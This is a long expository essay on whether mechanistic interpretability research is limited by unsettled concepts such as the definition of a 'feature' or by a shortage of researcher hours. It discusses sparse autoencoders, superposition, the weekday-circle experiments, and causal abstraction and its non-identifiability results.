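# Is interpretability research held back by unclear concepts or by a shortage of researcher hours?

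## What interpretability research does and how its limits can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the layout of the steps, but an automatic training process sets the numbers in them, so nobody writes down the procedure that the network follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out that procedure afterwards, as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah coined the name, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to a series of posts that researchers at the AI company OpenAI began in March 2020. The paper also identifies four current senses of the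 term, the broadest of which covers all interpretability research on AI.

Researchers disagree about what holds interpretability research back. Some think its basic concepts are too unsettled for more experiments to make much progress, because the field has not agreed on how to divide a network into parts or on a standard for correct explanations of those parts. Others think the existing concepts are good enough for now and that the field needs more researchers. The answer affects what to expect from AI systems that plan and run experiments, since these systems certainly add labour but may not add ideas.

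### Looking inside a network

A network's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they change with every word. If a layer produces 1,000 activations, researchers treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Much of their work consists of looking for meaningful directions in that space.

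A linear probe is the simplest way to find a direction in a network's activations that predicts a property such as sentiment. The researcher collects activations from, say, several thousand film reviews, labels each review as positive or negative, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe then classifies new reviews correctly, the activations contain information about sentiment. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations during a run and checks whether the output becomes more cheerful. Neither result shows how the network judges sentiment. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses this example to separate three claims, each of which needs its own test: that a direction predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model uses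 it to judge sentiment.

Full reverse engineering takes three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description against the network's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a standard example, in which a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The parts are attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The description is that some heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever came after it. To validate this, a researcher can disable the heads and check whether the prediction fails. Even then, the account covers only part of the path from input to output, and leaves out how the model recognises a repeating two-letter pattern.

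Validation is hard because an experiment can produce the predicted result even when the hypothesis is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit to the activations changed the model's answer as the researchers' hypothesis predicted. The direction they edited combined two components. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, along a route the model did not use without the edit. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a component is unused, because removing it may change nothing if the network has a backup pathway.

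The second and third steps depend on the first, because even a careful description of the wrong parts is not much use. The dispute about concepts therefore keeps returning to decomposition.

### Why neurons are the wrong parts

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they may not be the natural parts of a network, even though each produces a single activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores one possible explanation, that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, although researchers dispute the definition. This way of representing features is called superposition, and it relies on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

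The smallest interesting case is a layer with two neurons that has to represent three features. The layer's activations are points in a plane, and each feature has its own arrow of length 1 from the origin, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. When feature A alone is present at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. The same works for B and C, so two neurons can represent three features without error when only one feature is present at a time.

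If A and B appear together, A contributes 1 to its own reading and B contributes −0.5, for a total of 0.5. B's reading is also 0.5, and C's is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The right pair is detected, but at half its true strength. If all three features appear at once, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. These errors matter little if features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs that contain A also contain B or C.

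Elhage and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula. In a network without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i, Iᵢ is that feature's importance, and the sum on the right runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference between them. For three equally important features at 120 degrees, nothing is left out, and the interference comes to six pairs at 0.25 each, or 1.5. If the network instead drops one feature and gives the other two perpendicular arrows, the loss is only 1. So without a ReLU there is nothing to gain from squeezing in the third feature. With a ReLU, and with one feature present at a time, negative overlaps cost nothing. The triangle's loss falls to zero.

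An outside observer, however, does not know the arrows. Even someone who did could not tell from the activation alone which combination of features produced it, because many combinations produce the same activation. The three arrows sum to zero, so "A at strength 1" and "A at 2, B at 1, C at 1" describe the same point in the plane.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to recover such arrows. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes a list of m coefficients, z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

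z = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets c and b. Each column of D is one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls these learned directions latents. Anyone can inspect a latent, and the separate name distinguishes latents from features, which the model is only hypothesized to contain.

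The usual starting point for the loss is the version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error grows when the SAE loses part of what was in the activation, and the penalty, scaled by λ, grows when the SAE uses many latents at once. In the plane with three arrows, "A at 1" incurs a penalty of λ and "A at 2, B at 1, C at 1" incurs 4λ, so the loss is lower for the sparse reading. An SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every column of D. To prevent this, implementations often hold the columns to a fixed length, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

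Researchers choose two main settings, dictionary size and sparsity. Dictionary size, m, is usually several times the number of activations, and it limits how many distinct directions the SAE can learn. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), reconstruction error falls as a power law as the dictionary grows, and larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Sparsity controls how many latents can help describe any one activation. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Because the sparsity penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, it also makes the coefficients too small. Later designs avoid this. TopK SAEs set all but the K largest coefficients to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs set everything below a learned threshold to zero.

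The sparsity setting can greatly affect how many of the true directions an SAE recovers. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, the data came from 128 known directions, and a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20 but only 23.4% with K set to 50. In a real language model, the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't check recovery this way, and the loss doesn't show whether the SAE found them. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of a specified structure as a separate question from reconstruction and sparsity.

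In the example of the three arrows, suppose A and B nearly always occur together. The sum of their arrows has length 1 and points directly away from C. An SAE with a fourth latent along that sum can represent "A and B" with a single coefficient of 1, at a penalty of λ, whereas separate latents for A and B would incur a penalty of 2λ. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the loss favours a latent for "A and B", even though the data came from only three features. A pair that always occurs together may deserve to count as a single feature, but that depends on what a feature is, which further training cannot settle.

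### Two diagnoses

The argument that unclear concepts hold interpretability research back starts from gaps like these. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and notes that its practitioners share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that even the word "feature" is used for several different objects, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

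Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) fits the diagnosis into a historical pattern described by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's account, researchers normally solve puzzles with a shared set of concepts, but the puzzles they can't solve this way accumulate until the field enters a crisis. Sharkey thinks that interpretability has had such concepts all along, mostly inherited from neuroscience, and that the SAE-based work has now reached its crisis. One of the unsolved puzzles he lists is the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, which he believes causes many of the field's other conceptual problems. Sharkey has a stake in this argument because he works on a rival method that he offers as a possible way out of the crisis.

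On the labour side, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes interpretability as difficult, laborious work that requires careful analysis by a human specialist. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei says he wants more people to work on it. He runs Anthropic, an AI company with a large interpretability programme. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues more broadly that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, may need a lot of labour quickly, and that humans are slow and few.

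*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, sketches how AI agents might do interpretability work. In its example, a medical model suggests that a coughing patient who has just taken a long flight may have a lung infection. An AI agent chooses an interpretability tool and finds that latents for lung infection are strongly active while those for air travel and jet lag are inactive. The agent reports the imbalance and offers to correct it by steering. This would save a specialist much time, but the example assumes that the latents are the right things to look at, which the conceptual camp disputes.

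A conceptual bottleneck is a limit on progress that more work with the existing concepts and methods would not remove. A labour bottleneck is a limit that more researcher hours, human or automated, would remove. The two can overlap because inventing better concepts also takes hours, so someone could consistently hold that the field lacks concepts and that enough hours of the right kind would supply them. The disagreement is about whether more of the work the field mostly does now, such as training dictionaries, labelling latents and tracing circuits, would remove the limit.

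### What each diagnosis predicts

A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asked whether any of this changes what a typical researcher should do all day. It does if the two diagnoses imply different results from extra work. The three predictions below are inferences from the definitions, and neither camp has endorsed them.

One test is to have two teams decompose the same network independently. If labour is the limit, their early disagreements come from unfinished work, and their answers should converge with more data, tuning and checking. If concepts are the limit, each team will improve by its own standard but their answers will still differ, because the standards permit several answers. The test is fair only if the teams use different methods. Two groups that train the same kind of SAE on the same data may agree because they share an assumption, and Lamsiyah and colleagues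 warn that finding a latent in several dictionaries does not validate its meaning. A lasting difference may also be harmless if one team's parts translate neatly into the other's.

Benchmarks can also help test the two views. Researchers rarely measure understanding directly, and instead use proxy tasks, such as how well a written label predicts when a latent will be active, or how many planted directions a method recovers from artificial data. On the labour view, these proxies are sound, so a method that scores better on them should also do better on real models and real problems, perhaps after some delay. On the conceptual view, scores will rise without better performance on real models, because the benchmark assumes the doubtful concept. For example, a method tuned to recover sparse directions will do well on data made of sparse directions. Even success on real models is limited evidence,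 because a latent can be useful for control when the account of its role in the mechanism is wrong. Practical success therefore counts more against a conceptual limit on usefulness than against one on explanation.

Automated labour should, at least in principle, provide the sharpest test between the two diagnoses. If AI systems take over a share p of the work and do it in negligible time, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p). *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* gives the resulting speedups as twofold at 50% automation, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. On the labour view, interpretability should move along this curve as research agents improve. On the conceptual view, it will stall because the remaining share includes the conceptual work on which everything else depends. If finding the right concepts takes a fifth of the effort and agents cannot help with it, automating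 everything else will give at most a fivefold speedup.

Progress should be measured by disputes settled or model behaviours correctly explained, since both views predict that more researcher hours will produce more papers and experiments. The speed of that progress also matters. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* observes that if researchers' tasks could run in parallel, only the longest chain of dependent steps would set the pace. A thousand agents can label latents at the same time, but they can do little to shorten a line of thought in which each idea depends on the previous one. The essay is optimistic about automating interpretability because progress might be checked automatically, but it acknowledges that some theoretical advance may be necessary first.

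### Why the evidence will be mixed

Unclear concepts and a shortage of researcher hours can both limit the field at once. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a long review by many of the field's researchers, says that current methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. The history of SAEs contains examples of each. The shrunken coefficients were an engineering fault, and a burst of work within the existing framework produced gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs to deal with it, as we would expect if labour were the bottleneck. Over the same years, researchers did not reach an agreed definition of a feature.

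Even a single failure can have several causes. Suppose an SAE has no latent for some grammatical distinction that the model plainly makes. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four possible reasons: the distinction may not take the form of a single direction, the sparsity budget may be wrong, the training data may contain too few examples, or the encoder may fail to find the best code. Only the first clearly calls for a new concept. A researcher who changes all four conditions at once will not learn which of them mattered.

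A shortage of computing power can be mistaken for unclear concepts or for a shortage of researcher hours. Two teams whose dictionaries are too small for a large model may pick out different subsets of its directions. Extra hours will not reconcile their results, so the problem looks conceptual. If each experiment spends a week in a queue, the field looks short of staff. Researchers can test whether computing power is the limit by raising the computing budget while holding hours and methods constant.

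Poor measurement is harder to rule out, because all three predictions depend on someone's ability to tell a good result from a bad one. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats evaluating research output as a separate problem for automation, because agents may produce sound work faster than anyone can recognise it. Early work on probes shows how badly measurement can mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. The probes had looked informative because they lacked proper baselines. Running the same probe on an untrained network exposed this more directly than extra probing or a new theory of representation would have.

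## Competing definitions of a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" in at least five ways, and they need to settle on a definition to judge whether merging two properties that always occur together is an error in an SAE.

Some researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a person would recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Others mean something inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for the units of an SAE and treats their relation to human concepts as something to investigate. Researchers who think of a network as a compiled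 program often reserve "feature" for its computational primitives, the variables that the program works with. Those who decompose a network's weights define a feature as a property of the input that triggers a particular mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also lists single neurons and the nodes of circuits among the things called features.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that philosophers already have a distinction that clears up part of this confusion. The content of a representation is what it represents, and the vehicle is the internal state that represents it. In a mercury thermometer, the temperature is the content and the height of the column is the vehicle. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean the bridge or a direction in activation space. The distinction helps when one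 person is asking what a model represents and another is asking how. It doesn't settle which internal states count as vehicles, even among people who agree about the content.

### Counting the days of the week

The way language models represent the days of the week makes the definitions easy to compare. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group produced a circle with the seven days in calendar order, and another produced a circle of months.

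A circle needs two coordinates, so it could be one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or it separates into parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would separate this way if each breed had its own direction. A continuous circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are never independent, because one always narrows the other down to at most two values, and it can't be separated into lower-dimensional parts, because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real data are noisy, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on how irreducible they were. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th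 and the months 28th.

They also checked whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

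Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle. It treats months the same way. To work out what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, this gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, do the addition for all three and for plain sums. They represent the total through repeating components with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and have no special connection with a seven-day week. The circle is present at the word for the day, where Engels and colleagues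 intervened, but at the end of the prompt it appears only after the model has computed the answer.

The table applies each definition to this example. The counts are inferences from the definitions and the experiments.

| What a feature is | Features in the weekday example |
|---|---|
| A property that people recognise | Seven (Monday, Tuesday and so on), or one ("day of the week") |
| A direction in activation space | Two, enough to span the plane, or seven, one pointing at each day |
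| An irreducible subspace, as Engels and colleagues define it | One, with two dimensions |
| Whatever an SAE returns | As many as the dictionary allows: on an artificial circle, one SAE used two latents and another used ten |
| A computational primitive | The repeating components of the sum, none of which is the weekday circle |
| A property that triggers a mechanism | Perhaps one, "this prompt calls for addition", shared with months, hours and plain sums |

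Even the single two-dimensional feature is in some doubt. Engels and colleagues saw that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shift the activation towards Monday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by about a minute at most. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

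Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict weekday names, and one would most expect it for a concept with seven values, so colours may behave differently. The pattern still matters for counting features, because seven exact points would fail the strict test for irreducibility. Any two of them lie on a straight line, and so form a lower-dimensional part that never occurs together with the other five. The test is also purely statistical. Engels and colleagues considered a version based on what the model computes, but set it aside because it requires a particular set of prompts and so can't be used for an open-ended search.

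### The strong feature hypothesis

Much SAE research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, which covers some or many features, from a strong form, which covers all or nearly all of them. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, partly on SAEs, thinks the weak form has considerable evidence behind it. He questions the strong form combined with monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole computation, and a safety team could in principle search it for anything dangerous.

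The weekday circle counts against the strictest reading, in which every feature is one-dimensional. It is a mild counterexample because the circle still lies in a flat plane and adds to the rest of the activation in the usual way. Smith's objections would apply even if every such circle turned out to be a set of separate directions.

One of them is about concepts made out of other concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. Six latents would capture this, but an SAE with room to spare may learn nine, one for each combination, because one active latent for "red square" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. The nine latents are still useful for some purposes, such as letting a tester check nine cases instead of every image. But they wouldn't help predict how the model represents a combination missing from the data, as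 the six would. A larger set of latents can therefore explain less even if it reconstructs the activations better. Smith notes that, taken to the limit, an SAE could learn one latent for every data point.

Smith also doubts that every variable in a computation describes the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could work out its purpose from a list of the inputs that make it large, which is how researchers usually interpret a latent. Smith found a related problem in small language models. Several latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in the circuit he was studying, but seemed to have a more specific role on the inputs that activated them most strongly. Their meaning appeared to depend on where the network was using them.

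Smith's most radical objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, without any part of it representing that thing. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the mental board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point the player must act in accordance with the rules without looking them up. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that may prefer one move to another because it searched many possible continuations, so the reason for its choice isn't written down in any one place. The example is weaker than it looks because AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs around the network, and Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. It shows that a machine can have tacit knowledge, but not how much of it language models have.

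Smith isn't sure that any individual firmly believes the strong hypothesis, but he thinks research plans depend on it anyway, particularly the plan to list all of a model's features and check that each is safe. Researchers need only the weak form to find some examples of worrying behaviour, but they need the strong form to guarantee that there are no others.

One researcher commented on the essay that, with existing techniques, people can't tell whether the strong form is false or is true of directions they can't interpret. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test in isolation. He suggested that, if it were true, sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAEs ought to converge on one set of directions, and he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. Testing for this convergence would be a good use of extra researcher hours, though a failure to converge could also mean that SAEs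 are the wrong tool for finding the directions.

### Choosing a basis

Even if every feature were a direction, researchers would still need to choose which directions. The coordinates of an activation depend on the choice of axes, which mathematicians call a basis. Suppose that the network's next step multiplies the activation a by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix R, we can describe the same activation by new coordinates b = Ra and adjust the weights to V = WR⁻¹. Then

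Vb = WR⁻¹Ra = Wa

so the output is the same for every possible input. No amount of testing the model's behaviour will tell us whether a or b contains the real features.

Nonlinear steps favour some axes over others. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same activation is (1.41, 0), which a ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotated network therefore computes something different, which is a reason to treat individual neurons as the natural units, but neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Between layers, activations mostly add up, so there is much less reason to prefer one set of axes.

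Choosing a decomposition requires a further criterion, and the obvious candidates give different answers. Sparsity favours the nine coloured shapes, statistical irreducibility favours the weekday circle, and the role of each part in the computation favours the repeating components of a sum. A single criterion can also leave several answers tied. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on points spread evenly around an artificial circle, the latents also spread out around the circle, and rotating all ten together would have given an equally good solution. Different training runs can therefore produce different but equally valid dictionaries.

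The design of an SAE also sets a criterion for what counts as a feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this criterion from the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations crosses a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can pick out a single concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the K largest, and the regions become pyramids with their tips at the origin. This design works for concepts that lie at different angles. Because K is the same for every input, it also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

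An SAE can miss concepts that differ only in the length of an activation. Suppose that activations of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction represent three different concepts. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that includes length 2 also includes length 1 or length 3, so no latent responds to the middle concept alone. A TopK SAE sorts activations by angle, which is the same for all three, so it cannot distinguish them. Hindupur and colleagues report that, on both artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that broke the SAEs' assumptions, and that their new design recovered some of these concepts.

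Researchers need to know how a model arranges its concepts to choose the right SAE, but they were hoping to learn this from the SAE. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that a complete account of the true arrangement is still missing. A team with enough time could train every available design and compare the results, but it would still need a way to choose between the dictionaries. Reconstruction and sparsity scores aren't enough, because designs with similar scores can find different concepts. Testing whether edits to the model have the predicted effects might work better.

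The definition of a feature also affects what counts as recovering a curved shape. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), researchers who treat concepts as directions have recovered the shape once they find a fixed group of latents whose combinations cover the space that contains it. Researchers who treat concepts as points need landmarks along the shape itself, close enough together to reproduce it. In the weekday example, two latents that span the plane could satisfy the first group but give the second almost no information about the circle.

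### Can the field do without a definition?

Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the one correct decomposition. A biologist can explain the same animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules, and none of these explanations is the real one. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose. By this standard, the weekday circle and the decimal sum are both legitimate features, because the circle is useful for changing which day the model represents and the sum for explaining its arithmetic. If they are right, the conceptual problem is smaller than it seems, because researchers only have to state which sense of "feature" they are using. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), however, list the "ontology question" of interpretation and truth among the field's open problems in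 *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The position paper's best evidence that philosophy can improve experiments is a dispute over whether probes can find a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and described this as extracting a model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark altered activations along the directions that their own probes had found, and the model began to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Levinstein and Herrmann's point about the meaning of "belief" helped lead to this better experiment, but so did their tests of the original probes, which often failed on new kinds of statement.

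A common reply is that sciences often make progress before they define their basic terms. Genetics is the usual example. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what a gene was made of. Four years later, Alfred Sturtevant drew the first genetic map. In his 1934 Nobel lecture, Thomas Hunt Morgan said that geneticists disagreed about whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments.

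Geneticists could count and locate genes long before they knew what genes were made of, because breeding experiments gave them a shared way of telling genes apart. If genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring and B and C in 10%, and B lies between the other two, then A and C should separate in roughly 15%. Another laboratory could check this by repeating the crosses. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can read every activation and weight exactly, but they have no agreed procedure for deciding where one feature stops and the next begins. The comparison shows that a field can manage without a theory of what its units are, but it gives much less reason to think a field can manage without a way to count them.

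The later history of the gene gives more support to those who want to get on with the experiments. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer mapped genes in a virus so finely that the units of mutation, recombination and function turned out to have different sizes. The word "gene" had covered all three, and it took detailed laboratory work to distinguish them. Something similar has happened with the weekday circle. Within two years, and without an agreed definition of a feature, experiments had distinguished how a model stores a day from how it does arithmetic with it. Conceptual work also contributed, since Feucht and colleagues set out to test whether structure in a representation implies structure in the computation.

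The weekday counts are enough to show that "feature" is ambiguous, but analysis can't establish that the ambiguity slows research down, because a team can choose a meaning, state it and carry on. To show a slowdown, we would need to find disputes that survive after both sides have defined their terms and seen the same data, or work that had to be thrown away because it relied on the wrong meaning. Williams and colleagues don't estimate how often either happens.

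## Formal tests of what counts as an adequate explanation

Researchers can state exactly what an explanation of a very small network has to achieve and then check every candidate, so these networks are a good place to look for disputes that remain after terms are clearly defined. If several incompatible explanations pass, the cause can't be vague terms or missing data. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning the evidence and the stated criteria don't single out one explanation.

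### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm has to predict what the network does both when left alone and when someone changes its internal state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes SAEs, steering and many other interpretability methods in these terms.

Suppose a network sees four shapes and has to answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm works out L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair does, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. A researcher can test whether the network works this way in five steps:

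1. Map L to part of the network's internal state, such as a group of activations in the first layer.
2. Choose two inputs. Both pairs match in the base input and neither pair matches in the source input, so the right answer to each is "yes".
3. Intervene on the algorithm by running it on the base input with L taken from the source input. L is now false and R is still true, so the answer changes to "no".
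4. Intervene on the network by running it on the base input with the mapped activations copied from the source input.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

A "no" from the network would be good evidence for the map, because neither input produces that answer by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate causal abstraction, which does not require a perfect match.

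The map can match L to a direction that many neurons share, rather than to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, a common version of the test, does this by learning a rotation of the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and then rotates back.

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this test and others to a network small enough to search thoroughly, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", so a full explanation has to state which algorithm the network uses and where.

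The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and kept every interpretation of the circuit that agreed with the neurons' activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. Working in the opposite direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and used causal abstraction to look for them in the network. They found 159 maps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

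Two readings of one neuron can both fit every activation. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. The best description here is "sum", so some of the ambiguity may come from describing neurons as logic gates.

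The totals overstate the problem in one way, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and many explanations will fit so little behaviour. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it did not clearly fall further after four gates. It rose with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

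Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but repeated searches of language models also give different answers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five small Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D" followed by "A B C". In each model, they ran an automatic search for the responsible circuit three times on each of five word sets, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. The 75 circuits contained different connections, even when the words came from the same band. However, connections specific to one band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems to return one of many interchangeable circuits for a single computation. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different mechanisms,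 and the same tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. One of his questions about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar" and requires the model to identify "Simba" as an intermediate step. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question about the main character, which changed the answer to "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three small models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Both subsets may carry copies of the same information, so this is weaker evidence of rival explanations than the XOR results.

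### When the map can be anything

Even a perfect score can be meaningless if the map is complicated enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that copy values from other inputs, as in the example with shapes, and makes five assumptions:

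- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Transformers, the networks behind language models, almost certainly represent different inputs differently before training, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

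The theorem holds because an unlimited map can itself do the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them and compute the value the algorithm would give L. After a swap, the map can look up activations that make the later layers produce the required answer.

Maps of this kind can be learned. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then say that one of them gives something away. The model has to name the other person, and the candidate algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. When the map was a reversible eight-layer neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, and even before training, when its weights were random. Yet the model only began to learn the task at around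 step 3,000. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose as the model learned the task.

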